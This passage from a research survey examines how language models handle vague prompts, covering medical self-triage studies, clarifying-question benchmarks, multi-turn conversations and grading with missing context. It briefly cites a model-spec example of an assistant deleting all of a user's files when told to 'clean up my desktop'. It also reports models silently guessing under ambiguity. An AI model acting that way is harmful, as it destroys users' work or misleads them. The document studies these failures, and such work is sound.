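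$$M + R + (1-w)H < H, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w > \frac{M+R}{H}$$

On GDPval's public tasks, $H$ averaged 404 minutes, $R$ averaged 109, and GPT-5 took about 4.5. It therefore had to succeed more than 28% of the time. Its win rate with full prompts was 39%, which made the expert about 1.12 times as fast. A vague prompt that lowered the rate by 11 percentage points would have removed the whole saving. (GPT-5 is now old, and a better model has more room before it reaches that point.)

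A person without the expertise is worse off, because they can't review the work properly or do the job themselves if the model fails.

### What patients leave out, and what they do with the answer

Bean and colleagues observed that situation directly in their study of the British public. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors then listed the relevant conditions. The scenarios included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to choose what to tell the model. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

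The models named relevant conditions far more often when given the full scenarios than in conversation, and their ranking also changed. Of the three, Command R+ scored lowest with the full scenarios (90.8%) and highest when people described the case (73.2%), although the margins of error of about six points overlap.

Of the 16 sampled participants whose first message left out necessary information, seven mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model, and nine never did. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards one explanation. One participant seems to have withheld information to test whether the model's suggestions were right.

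More detail didn't always improve the answers. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more information. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

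Leaving details out of the prompts did less damage than the loss of relevant conditions between the conversations and the participants' final answers. The share of cases with a relevant condition roughly halved between the two. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

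A list of possibilities is the natural reply to a vague description, and a doctor could use it well. But these participants needed the model to choose, or at least to explain how to choose. The knee patient might have the same problem with a balanced list containing the gel, paracetamol and ibuprofen.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used a model, which implies that roughly 46% of the control group succeeded. One possible reason is that a web page lists symptoms the reader hadn't thought of, so they can recognise what matters instead of having to volunteer it. Bean and colleagues did not test this explanation. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and both tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

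The participants were acting out written cases, so they had no pain or worry of their own to report. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice. The researchers don't assume that this would help users, because the models' high scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them.

Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for the participants. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. The scenarios in which it did well also differed from those in which people did well. A model playing a confused patient may still mention the symptoms that matter. The vague queries in UNDERSPEC-DR also came from a model, so they may differ from real ones in ways that GPT-4o did not detect.

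### Giving credit for seeking context

A rubric can reward a model for seeking missing context. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. According to *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), HealthBench's labels describe kinds of behaviour, including seeking context, expressing uncertainty and referring emergencies. OpenAI also counts recognising when more context is needed as part of progress in health in its June 2026 page *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*.

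For the vague knee question, a physician writing HealthBench criteria could give points for asking which blood pressure tablet the patient takes, though a reply that asked this would earn almost nothing in UNDERSPEC-DR. But HealthBench scores a single reply to a fixed conversation, so it can't test whether the patient would know the answer or whether the model would use it well.

Flathers and colleagues provide recent scores for one part of the benchmark. They selected the 610 conversations that concern mental health and tested 20 models, with three judge models scoring the replies:

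| Model | All 610 conversations, score out of 100 | The 119 hard ones, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.7 | 40.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.4 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 41.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 61.2 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0 | 40.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.1 | 35.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.8 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.2 | 22.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.6 | 0.0 |

The top five are effectively tied on the full set. Kimi K3 scored well below the older Kimi K2.6. No model scored above 42 on the 119 conversations that OpenAI classes as hard. These scores are a weak guide to how well current models handle vague questions because they combine all the physicians' criteria. A model could earn 60 points by giving clear and accurate information while rarely asking for context.

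According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI had one group of physicians write replies to typical health conversations and another group compare them with replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that the physicians and older models failed to ask for more context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant did. The comparison may be a little unfair to the physicians, because a doctor who has to write a single reply may feel obliged to give an answer, while one in a consultation can ask one question at a time.

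Questions are useful only if people answer them. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, interviewed people who tried several versions of a Google chatbot on their own health problems. One participant said one of their main difficulties was deciding how much information to give. In the first round, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before it answered. In the second, the chatbot placed its questions among long answers, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as things to think about privately.

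The researchers then trained a version to ask questions consistently and showed its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. In a blinded trial, 130 people used both this version and an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The trained version asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for Gemini. People found the trained version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which they would use in future.

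The trial can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the new layout. Sayres and colleagues also measured people's opinions of the chatbots but didn't test whether the extra questions led to more accurate advice.

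## Noticing that a prompt is vague, and asking

People who answer questions for a living often get vague ones. For *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis (2025) interviewed 26 of them, including doctors, nurses, lawyers, librarians and a hotel concierge, about how they handle difficult questions from the public.

### How experts handle a layperson's question

When a question is too broad, experts "zoom in" by asking for carefully chosen details. Guests often ask the concierge, "What's the best restaurant on the Las Vegas strip?" She first asks what type of food they want, because knowing their budget would still leave too many restaurants to choose from.

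When a question is too narrow, experts "zoom out". For example, a patient with a high white blood cell count had searched the internet and asked whether it could be lymphoma. The doctor explained that the patient had none of the risk factors, and they discussed the more likely causes.

Other questions obscure what the person really needs, and experts "reframe" them. One patient asked a diabetes nurse, "Will I need insulin forever?" The nurse looked into why the patient was asking and found a worry about no longer qualifying for a weight-loss drug, which a correct answer about insulin would not have addressed.

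Experts don't always ask, though. A travel agent finds that clients dislike giving a budget, so she offers a cheap destination and a luxurious one and sees how they react. A financial planner told clients who hoped to retire by 70 that they would have to work until 73 if they kept to their current plans, and she specified which plans so that they could change them.

These are the experts' own accounts, and nobody measured whether their methods led to better answers. But the methods include most of the options a model has.

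### Four possible responses

When a prompt is vague, a model can answer based on its best guess without saying so, state the assumption behind its answer, cover several interpretations in one reply, or ask a clarifying question.

The vague ankle question can be used to compare these options. Suppose again that there is a 0.8 chance the user can take ibuprofen safely, and that a suitable answer scores 0.9 and an unsuitable one 0.2. Asking a question lowers the score by 0.1 because it takes time and patience, and so does correcting a wrong assumption afterwards. Covering both cases lowers the score by 0.05 because the reply is longer. The last column shows the results if a wrong guess is dangerous and scores −1.

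| Response | Average score | If a wrong guess is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Answer silently | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| State the assumption, and the user always notices if it is wrong | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| State the assumption, and the user notices a quarter of the time | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Cover both cases | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ask | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Stating an assumption works best when the user can spot a wrong one, since then only the users the model misjudged have to spend time correcting it. A doctor could easily do so, but a layperson who reads "assuming you don't take a diuretic" may not know that their blood pressure tablet contains a diuretic. Stating an assumption also does little good if the model acts on it at once and the action can't be undone.

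If each further case lowers the score by another 0.05, a reply that covers four cases scores 0.75, and asking is better. When one reading is almost certainly right, it makes sense for the model to answer without mentioning the others, since a note about an unlikely reading is just clutter.

Asking depends on whether the user can answer. Let $p$ be the chance that the best guess is right, $a$ and $b$ the scores for a right and a wrong guess, $q$ the chance that the user can answer the question, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the model falls back on its guess when the user can't answer, asking beats guessing silently when

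$$c < q\,(1-p)\,(a-b)$$

If the user is sure to know the answer, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so a question with a penalty of 0.1 is worth asking. If the user has only a 50% chance of knowing, the right-hand side falls to 0.07 and the question isn't worth asking. But if a wrong guess is also dangerous, the right-hand side is 0.19, so the question is worth asking even at a 50% chance.

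A model can also ask questions to find out how much the user knows. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) lists examples, such as asking for the reasons behind a choice or for an exception to a rule. These seem better suited to a long tutoring session than to answering someone who wants to know what to take for a sprain.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model has to notice that a prompt is vague before it can deliberately choose among these responses. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask about it, using 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset. The dataset labels 575 of these as ambiguous, including "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

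Ten models answered a set of questions in one test and judged whether the same questions were ambiguous in another. Nine of them correctly labelled more than half of the ambiguous questions. When asked to answer, though, the models typically did so more than 95% of the time. No model asked a clarifying question about more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, and seven did so for less than 1%.

Su and Cardie describe this as knowing but not showing. The "knowing" is weaker than it sounds, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous:

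| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Six of the ten models labeled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked needlessly for 62% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B could hardly distinguish clear questions from ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more than any other model, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones.

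The test also gave models little reason to ask. According to Su and Cardie, the prompt told them to answer directly. A wrong guess about an actress does no harm, so the result might be different for a question about medicines.

Giving models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them even less likely to ask for clarification. With the passages, GPT-4o recognised 62.4% of ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80.3% without them. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, which would be a problem for any system that searches before it replies.

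Models also tended to overlook missing scope, which people cited much more often than models did when explaining why a question was ambiguous. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. Missing scope was also the most common gap in the queries that researchers typed into a deep research agent.

All ten models are old. (Most of the paper refers to Claude 3.5 models, but one appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models instead, so it isn't entirely clear which ones Su and Cardie tested.)

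### What newer agents ask about

Newer models do ask for clarification, at least when they can't continue without it. *AM-Bench* tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four harnesses, which are the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its actions.

The researchers took 48 computer tasks and wrote six vague versions of each by making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete prompt asked for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asked for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal named the file without saying what to produce. There were 20,160 runs in all.

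Nobody replied to the agents' questions. The researchers instead estimated how much a reply would have helped. Let $J$ be 1 if a run succeeded and 0 if not, let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked a question, and let $F$ be the same system's average success on the complete version of the task. The estimated result is

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F$$

so a run in which the agent asked gets the score the agent would have expected with a complete prompt.

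| Version of the task | Runs that succeeded | Estimate if someone had answered the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, nearly tripling the success rate, and least when a constraint was unclear. The estimates imply that agents asked in very roughly 30% of the runs with a missing goal and about 4% of those with a missing constraint.

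The zero for missing constraints is harsh, since agents failed for breaking rules that the prompt didn't mention. A new employee might not ask about such a rule either. The ambiguous constraints are better evidence of a weakness, because those prompts mentioned a restriction but left its limits unclear. Asking questions would still have raised success by only about 3 percentage points.

How often an agent asked depended heavily on its harness. With NullClaw, agents asked in 26.6% of the vague runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. Testing a model in one harness is therefore a poor guide to how often it will ask in another. No harness suited every model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on vague tasks by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

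These rates, and GPT-5.4's rates as a research agent, are well above those of Su and Cardie's models. The tasks are too different to tell how much of the increase comes from better models.

### The right question takes specialist knowledge

A model can ask several sensible questions and still not ask the one that would clear up what the user meant. *Asking but Missing* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having models write short programs to answer questions about tables of data. For example, "Which districts had the most withdrawals?" could mean the largest number of withdrawals or the largest total amount. In the failures the paper describes, a model asks how to handle ties or missing values, gets correct answers, and then ranks by the wrong quantity.

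The researchers split the work into three stages. The model first listed its questions without writing any code. A second system then answered them, using the data and a reference program that gave the intended result. Finally, the model wrote its own program. This raised the accuracy of all twelve models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 72.4% to 81.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 37.9% to 66.4%.

For four of the models, the researchers traced each remaining error to the stage where it began. The most common cause was a decision the model hadn't asked about, which accounted for 38.6% of Qwen3-Max's errors and 72.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini made fewer errors overall, but more of them had this cause (203, compared with 156 for Qwen3-Max). It usually asked only one or two questions per task, while Qwen3-Max more often asked three or more.

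These shares are approximate, because a model assigned the causes and the researchers checked only a sample. They attributed each error to the earliest stage where something went wrong, which tends to raise the share attributed to unasked questions. They also treated the reference program as what the user wanted, although some of its behaviour, such as how it handles an empty result, may be arbitrary.

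The most useful finding comes from giving the model a checklist. In one version of the test, the model could ask any question. In another, the prompt told it to consider which data to use, which rules to apply, how to calculate the result, what form the result should take, and how to handle unusual cases.

| Model | No questions | Free choice of questions | Questions guided by the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
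| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.9% | 48.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59.9% | 63.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.1% | 65.2% | 75.0% |

The checklist helped each model more than permission to ask questions did. Some of this gain may not carry over to other tasks, because the researchers built the checklist from models' errors on the same benchmark. Asking more questions also got the models more hints from a system that could see the reference program.

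Still, the checklist substituted for specialist knowledge by showing the model where important gaps tend to be. Without such knowledge, a model might ask the knee patient obvious questions, such as how long the knee has hurt, how bad the pain is and whether the joint swells. None of these would reveal the diuretic. A model is likely to ask about blood pressure drugs only if it connects them with the danger of ibuprofen.

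The same problem limits what users can do for themselves. Freeman and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Naomi Miyake and Donald Norman, who argued that novices lack the framework needed to ask good questions.

A good question must also be one the user can answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 real reports of software problems. GPT-4o shortened each report, and another copy of GPT-4o, which had the full version, played the user. Two Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions per problem as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked for technical details that a typical user wouldn't know.

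For the knee patient, this means asking for the name on the box and then looking up the ingredients. "Do you take a diuretic?" is a worse question, because the patient may wrongly answer no.

When the prompt required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku learned almost exactly the same amount from their questions, measured by how much the answers added to the shortened report. But Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%, so most of that difference probably comes from ability rather than from the information they gained.

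Getting models to ask at the right time was harder. In another experiment, each agent received either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any on 44% of the shortened reports. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, that failure rate fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly on only 3% of the full reports. The same prompt made Llama 3.1 70B ask questions on 93% of the full reports, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked any.

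These models are old too, and real users would have less patience than GPT-4o. The shortened reports also contained error messages or pieces of code less often than real vague reports do.

### When the missing details arrive later

Asking helps only if the model uses the reply well. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user supplies details one at a time. They split 600 complete prompts into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message.

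One prompt asks how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the version split across messages, only the last message mentions the melting. Until then, the obvious answer is 60/20 = 3 hours. Melting removes eight snowballs an hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and the right answer is 60/12 = 5 hours. A model that has already answered 3 hours has to change its answer.

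Across six kinds of task and 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the details arrived gradually. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, scores stayed at about 95% of their original level, so splitting up the details had removed little information.

The models could still do the tasks some of the time. Laban and colleagues ran ten conversations for each prompt and found that the best results fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst more than doubled. They also found that models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier attempts. The two models that reasoned step by step before answering did no better. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting a prompt into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

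On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original prompt and 59.1 when the details came gradually. A final message that restated all the details recovered about half of the loss, raising the score to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the details as a list in a new conversation. A user whose conversation has gone wrong is therefore better off collecting all the details and starting again than adding another correction.

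This is an indirect test of asking, because the user kept supplying details whether or not the model had asked for them. A model that asked before answering would have no early mistake to carry forward, so its performance might drop less. The result still casts doubt on the estimates in *AM-Bench*, which assume that a late reply is as good as a complete prompt.

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published results from the same test for the leading models of late 2026. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) still cites the 39% drop as its evidence for the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains models to overcome the problem and uses the same benchmark, but its five models have only 3 to 14 billion parameters.

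### Why training may discourage questions

Su and Cardie blame the rewards used in training. If raters prefer direct answers, a model learns to give them even when it could have pointed out an ambiguity.

The way raters compare replies could produce this effect even if the raters are sensible. Suppose a rater who can take ibuprofen wrote the vague ankle question. One reply recommends ibuprofen and the other only asks about medical history, so the rater prefers the first. With the figures used earlier, this would happen in about 80% of comparisons. Asking would still score higher on average (0.80 compared with 0.76), but its benefit comes in the next message, which the rater never sees. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" similarly encourage guessing.

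Su and Cardie did not test this explanation. The best evidence that training matters comes from the Google health chatbot, which after training asked questions far more often than an ordinary Gemini model did. This shows that training can make a model ask more questions, but it doesn't show that earlier rewards were the reason models seldom asked. Most people in that project's first round liked being asked questions, so raters may dislike them less than the explanation assumes. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on ratings of single replies and the other on ratings of whole conversations, and compare how often they ask questions.

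If training rewarded every question, a model could earn the reward by asking about trivial things. *Asking What Matters* (2026) avoids this in software tasks by measuring how much each type of missing information affects success, then basing the training goals on those measurements instead of on general ideas of what a good question looks like. The method needs tasks with a clear test of success, which most requests for advice lack.

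### What developers tell their models to do

In *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic trains its Claude models on, Askell and Carlsmith reject both "naive instruction-following" and "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. By that standard, a model would fail if it silently guessed which tablet the knee patient takes or if it replied with ten questions.

They generally favour judgement over fixed rules, partly because training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour more broadly. For example, a model taught always to recommend professional help might learn to prioritise avoiding blame over helping the person it is talking to. A rule that a model must always ask before giving medical advice could have the same effect.

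One guideline in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document setting out its own rules, is to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask as appropriate.

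In that example the model should clearly ask, because a wrong guess could do serious harm and a stated assumption would come too late. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide the harder cases. In *AM-Bench*, agents rarely asked about unclear limits on what they were allowed to do. Its five models included two from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

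## How evaluations separate the two effects and grade the answers

A model may score low on a vague specialist request because it needed more information or because it needed more expertise. Telling these causes apart takes at least four scores, and each score depends on a grader who can recognise a good answer.

### Four scores instead of one

Like the four versions of the pain question, the ideal experiment crosses the two conditions. It gives the model ordinary and specialist tasks, each with a complete and a vague prompt. The average scores in this example are invented:

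| | Complete prompt | Vague prompt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Specialist tasks | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

With complete prompts, the model scores 0.10 lower on specialist tasks, which is the effect of difficulty alone. On ordinary tasks, vagueness also costs 0.10. If the two effects simply added up, the model would score 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.60 on vague specialist prompts. It actually scores 0.45, so the combination costs a further 0.15. Statisticians call this an interaction:

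$$I = (0.70 - 0.45) - (0.80 - 0.70) = 0.15$$

Wen et al. and Patwardhan et al. varied how much information the prompt contained but used only specialist tasks, so their experiments can't measure whether the effect of a vague prompt depends on how much expert knowledge the task needs.

Whether vagueness and the need for expert knowledge interact can depend on the scale. Suppose vague prompts lowered the share of good answers from 0.95 to 0.90 on ordinary tasks and from 0.50 to 0.32 on specialist ones. The loss on specialist tasks is much larger in percentage points, but the odds of a good answer fall by slightly more than half in both cases (from 19 to 9, and from 1 to 0.47). A researcher would therefore report an interaction when comparing percentage points but not when comparing odds.

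The complete specialist prompt also must not do the expert's work for the model. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 40 tasks in which one side has to convince another that a mathematical claim is true by answering its challenges. The model completed 9 tasks at first, 9 when the prompt added a student's general directions, such as to use an "invariant", and 22 when it gave an expert's directions, including which structure to look for and what to calculate. Because the expert's directions contain specialist knowledge, the gain doesn't show how well the model would do with a prompt that was complete but left that knowledge out.

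### A small crossed experiment

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the crossed design in *Wrong with Confidence*. They took 78 general and 64 specialist questions and made a vague copy of each by removing the person or thing it was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models answered both versions. The table shows how often the models were wrong when they attempted an answer. The two approximate figures follow from the paper's totals.

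| | Complete question | Vague question |
|---|---|---|
| General | 28.9% | about 41% |
| Specialist | about 51% | 67.2% |

Vagueness raised the error rate by roughly 12 percentage points for general questions and 16 for specialist ones. Measured in odds, its effect was about the same for both (a ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no interaction). At face value, vagueness and difficulty each increased errors, but neither strengthened the other's effect.

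The specialist questions are a weak point, however. More than half came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and many of those need no professional training. Another 14 questions, some of them general, came from multiple-choice tests and referred to options that the models never saw, even in the versions meant to be complete. With only 142 questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate interaction between vagueness and the need for expert knowledge.

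The error rates exclude the 33.7% of vague questions for which the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. Across all the questions, the share of correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8% when detail was removed, and the share of wrong answers fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. The missing detail still caused errors. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, 97 answers went from right to wrong and only 20 from wrong to right. When the models attempted a vague question, they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context only 5.7% of the time.

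Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, held the problem fixed and changed only its presentation. In one condition they replaced a stated detail with one the model had to infer from the rest of the prompt. Average accuracy for five small open models fell from 88.9% to 81.0% on mathematical problems, from 48.6% to 37.3% on analogies, and from 91.3% to 54.4% on questions about chains of linked events. These prompts still determine the answer, so they aren't vague in the usual sense. The result is easier to interpret because a perfect reader would have lost no accuracy. Accuracy fell most on the task where it had been highest, so unclear prompts don't always reduce accuracy more on harder tasks.

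Two other studies come close to the crossed design. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied how clear an instruction was, how well it identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. All 69 groups of tasks came from one specialist field, running software systems, so the study had no ordinary tasks for comparison.

*Eliciting Specifications* (2026) gave models basic and advanced tasks, with and without a chance to clarify the request. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked with GPT-5.6, a budget of three clarifications raised success by 8.3 percentage points on basic tasks and 3.7 on advanced ones. With a budget of ten, the gains were 4.6 points on basic tasks and 8.6 on advanced ones. Each gain amounts to between three and nine tasks, and according to the paper, these results don't show that difficulty changes the benefit of asking.

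### An expert with the same vague prompt

No historian could say which tribe "this chief" belonged to, so much of the loss in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues was unavoidable. Researchers could measure how much by giving human experts the same vague prompts.

Suppose, in the invented example, that pharmacists scored 0.90 with the complete specialist prompts and 0.75 with the vague ones. They lost 0.15 and the model lost 0.25, so about 0.10 of the model's loss was avoidable. If the pharmacists also lost 0.10 on the ordinary tasks, as the model did, their own interaction would be 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, because the details missing from the specialist prompts were more important. Only the remaining 0.10 of the model's 0.15 interaction would reflect a weakness in handling missing details.

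The experts and the model must work under the same rules. If pharmacists may ask which tablet the patient takes, the model must be able to ask and get an answer. The experts' score is only a lower bound on the best possible score, since a model might guess the likely tablet better than a pharmacist does.

No one seems to have published the full design with this control. The nearest work is *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could find the one important gap in a description of a research method. Many of the gaps were real and had held up people trying to reproduce published work. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 9.6% for finding the real gaps, but when told what the gap was, it proposed a suitable fix 80.6% of the time. Researchers who read the same incomplete descriptions found the gaps more often than the models did.

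The 9.6% figure comes from a strict measure, because the model also had to assign each gap to the correct one of ten categories. Without that requirement, its accuracy on a simpler measure rose from 16.0% to 40.5%. The comparison with researchers also measures only how well gaps are noticed, not how well questions are answered despite them. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), in which people sorted benchmark questions into answerable ones and ones with no definite answer, has the same limit.

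### Vague questions in standard tests

Evaluations can also include vague questions by accident. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to label questions from four widely used tests of factual knowledge. It labelled 15.9% of TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of FRAMES questions as vague, with Natural Questions and HotpotQA in between. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on the vague questions in every test.

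One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". They are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The answer key accepts only Mendelssohn, so Gemini got no credit for answering Wagner. Someone who saw only the scores would mistake this for a lack of knowledge.

The percentages are rough because the labelling model's labels matched an expert's on only 77% of 150 questions. A model that wrongly flagged 23% of clear questions would label 23% of a test vague even if every question was clear. Some of the flagged questions also look difficult rather than vague. One from FRAMES asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The model flagged it because historians dispute the cause of death.

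The researchers' experiment with rewritten questions provides better evidence. Complete versions of the questions raised GPT-4o's score, as they did on HotpotQA, from 37.0% to 57.3% on Natural Questions and from 24.4% to 41.6% on FRAMES. Only one of the eight scores fell, Gemini's on TriviaQA, from 76.0% to 74.4%. These gains are also upper limits.

### Giving graders the missing context

When an open request is vague, graders have to guess what the user wanted. Malaviya and colleagues developed a method to handle this in 2024. They sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare models and had GPT-4o label each query with one or more types. It labeled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and 2% as ambiguous.

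Three models unanimously labeled 1,881 of the queries as needing more context. For each of these, a model generated up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question is whether the user has high blood pressure. The researchers then picked one answer to each question to create a consistent imaginary user, and showed graders the follow-up questions with the chosen answers. People who checked a sample of the follow-up questions found about 76% of them important.

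Graders compared pairs of answers in three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the graders had the context. In the second, only the graders had it, and in the third, both did. The table shows how often each model won in one of the three model pairings. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Who had the context | People preferred GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Judge models preferred GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash |
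|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Graders only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Graders and models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

Context can therefore reverse a ranking. Judge models changed their preference even when the answers stayed the same, but people did so only when the answering models had also used the context to write new answers. This suggests that GPT-4o was better at adapting to a particular user. The human results come from at most 100 queries for each pair of models, so differences of a few points mean little.

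Context also made graders agree more. For the same two models, giving only the graders the context raised the average share who sided with the majority from 71% to 75% among people and from 68% to 78% among judge models. Only the increase among judge models was significant. If graders chose at random between two answers, the average would be 75% for three people and about 69% for five judge models, though the option to declare a tie lowers both baselines somewhat. Without context, then, the graders agreed little more than they would by chance.

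Graders with context also cited style, tone or length less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points. A grader who doesn't know who asked about coffee has little to judge except how well the answer reads.

The same method can show which users a default answer suits. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer queries without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant the answers would be to different users. Gemini rated the answers as more relevant to people with a basic understanding of the topic than to experts. The researchers checked Gemini's ratings against people's on three traits, which did not include expertise, and found only weak to moderate agreement.

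Later work suggests that context doesn't help every grader. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave judge models extra information explaining a user's request. This information consistently improved their safety judgements on one set of prompts but had no significant effect on another.

### Who can recognise an expert answer

Even with a complete prompt, a grader without expertise may prefer a familiar answer to a better one. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 as a judge with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For 25 requests in each field, the experts and GPT-4 chose between an answer by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

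| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Experts agreed with one another | 75% | 72% |

Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the judge's agreement was roughly halfway between guessing and the level among experts. Telling the judge to act as an expert added only 4 points, or one request in 25.

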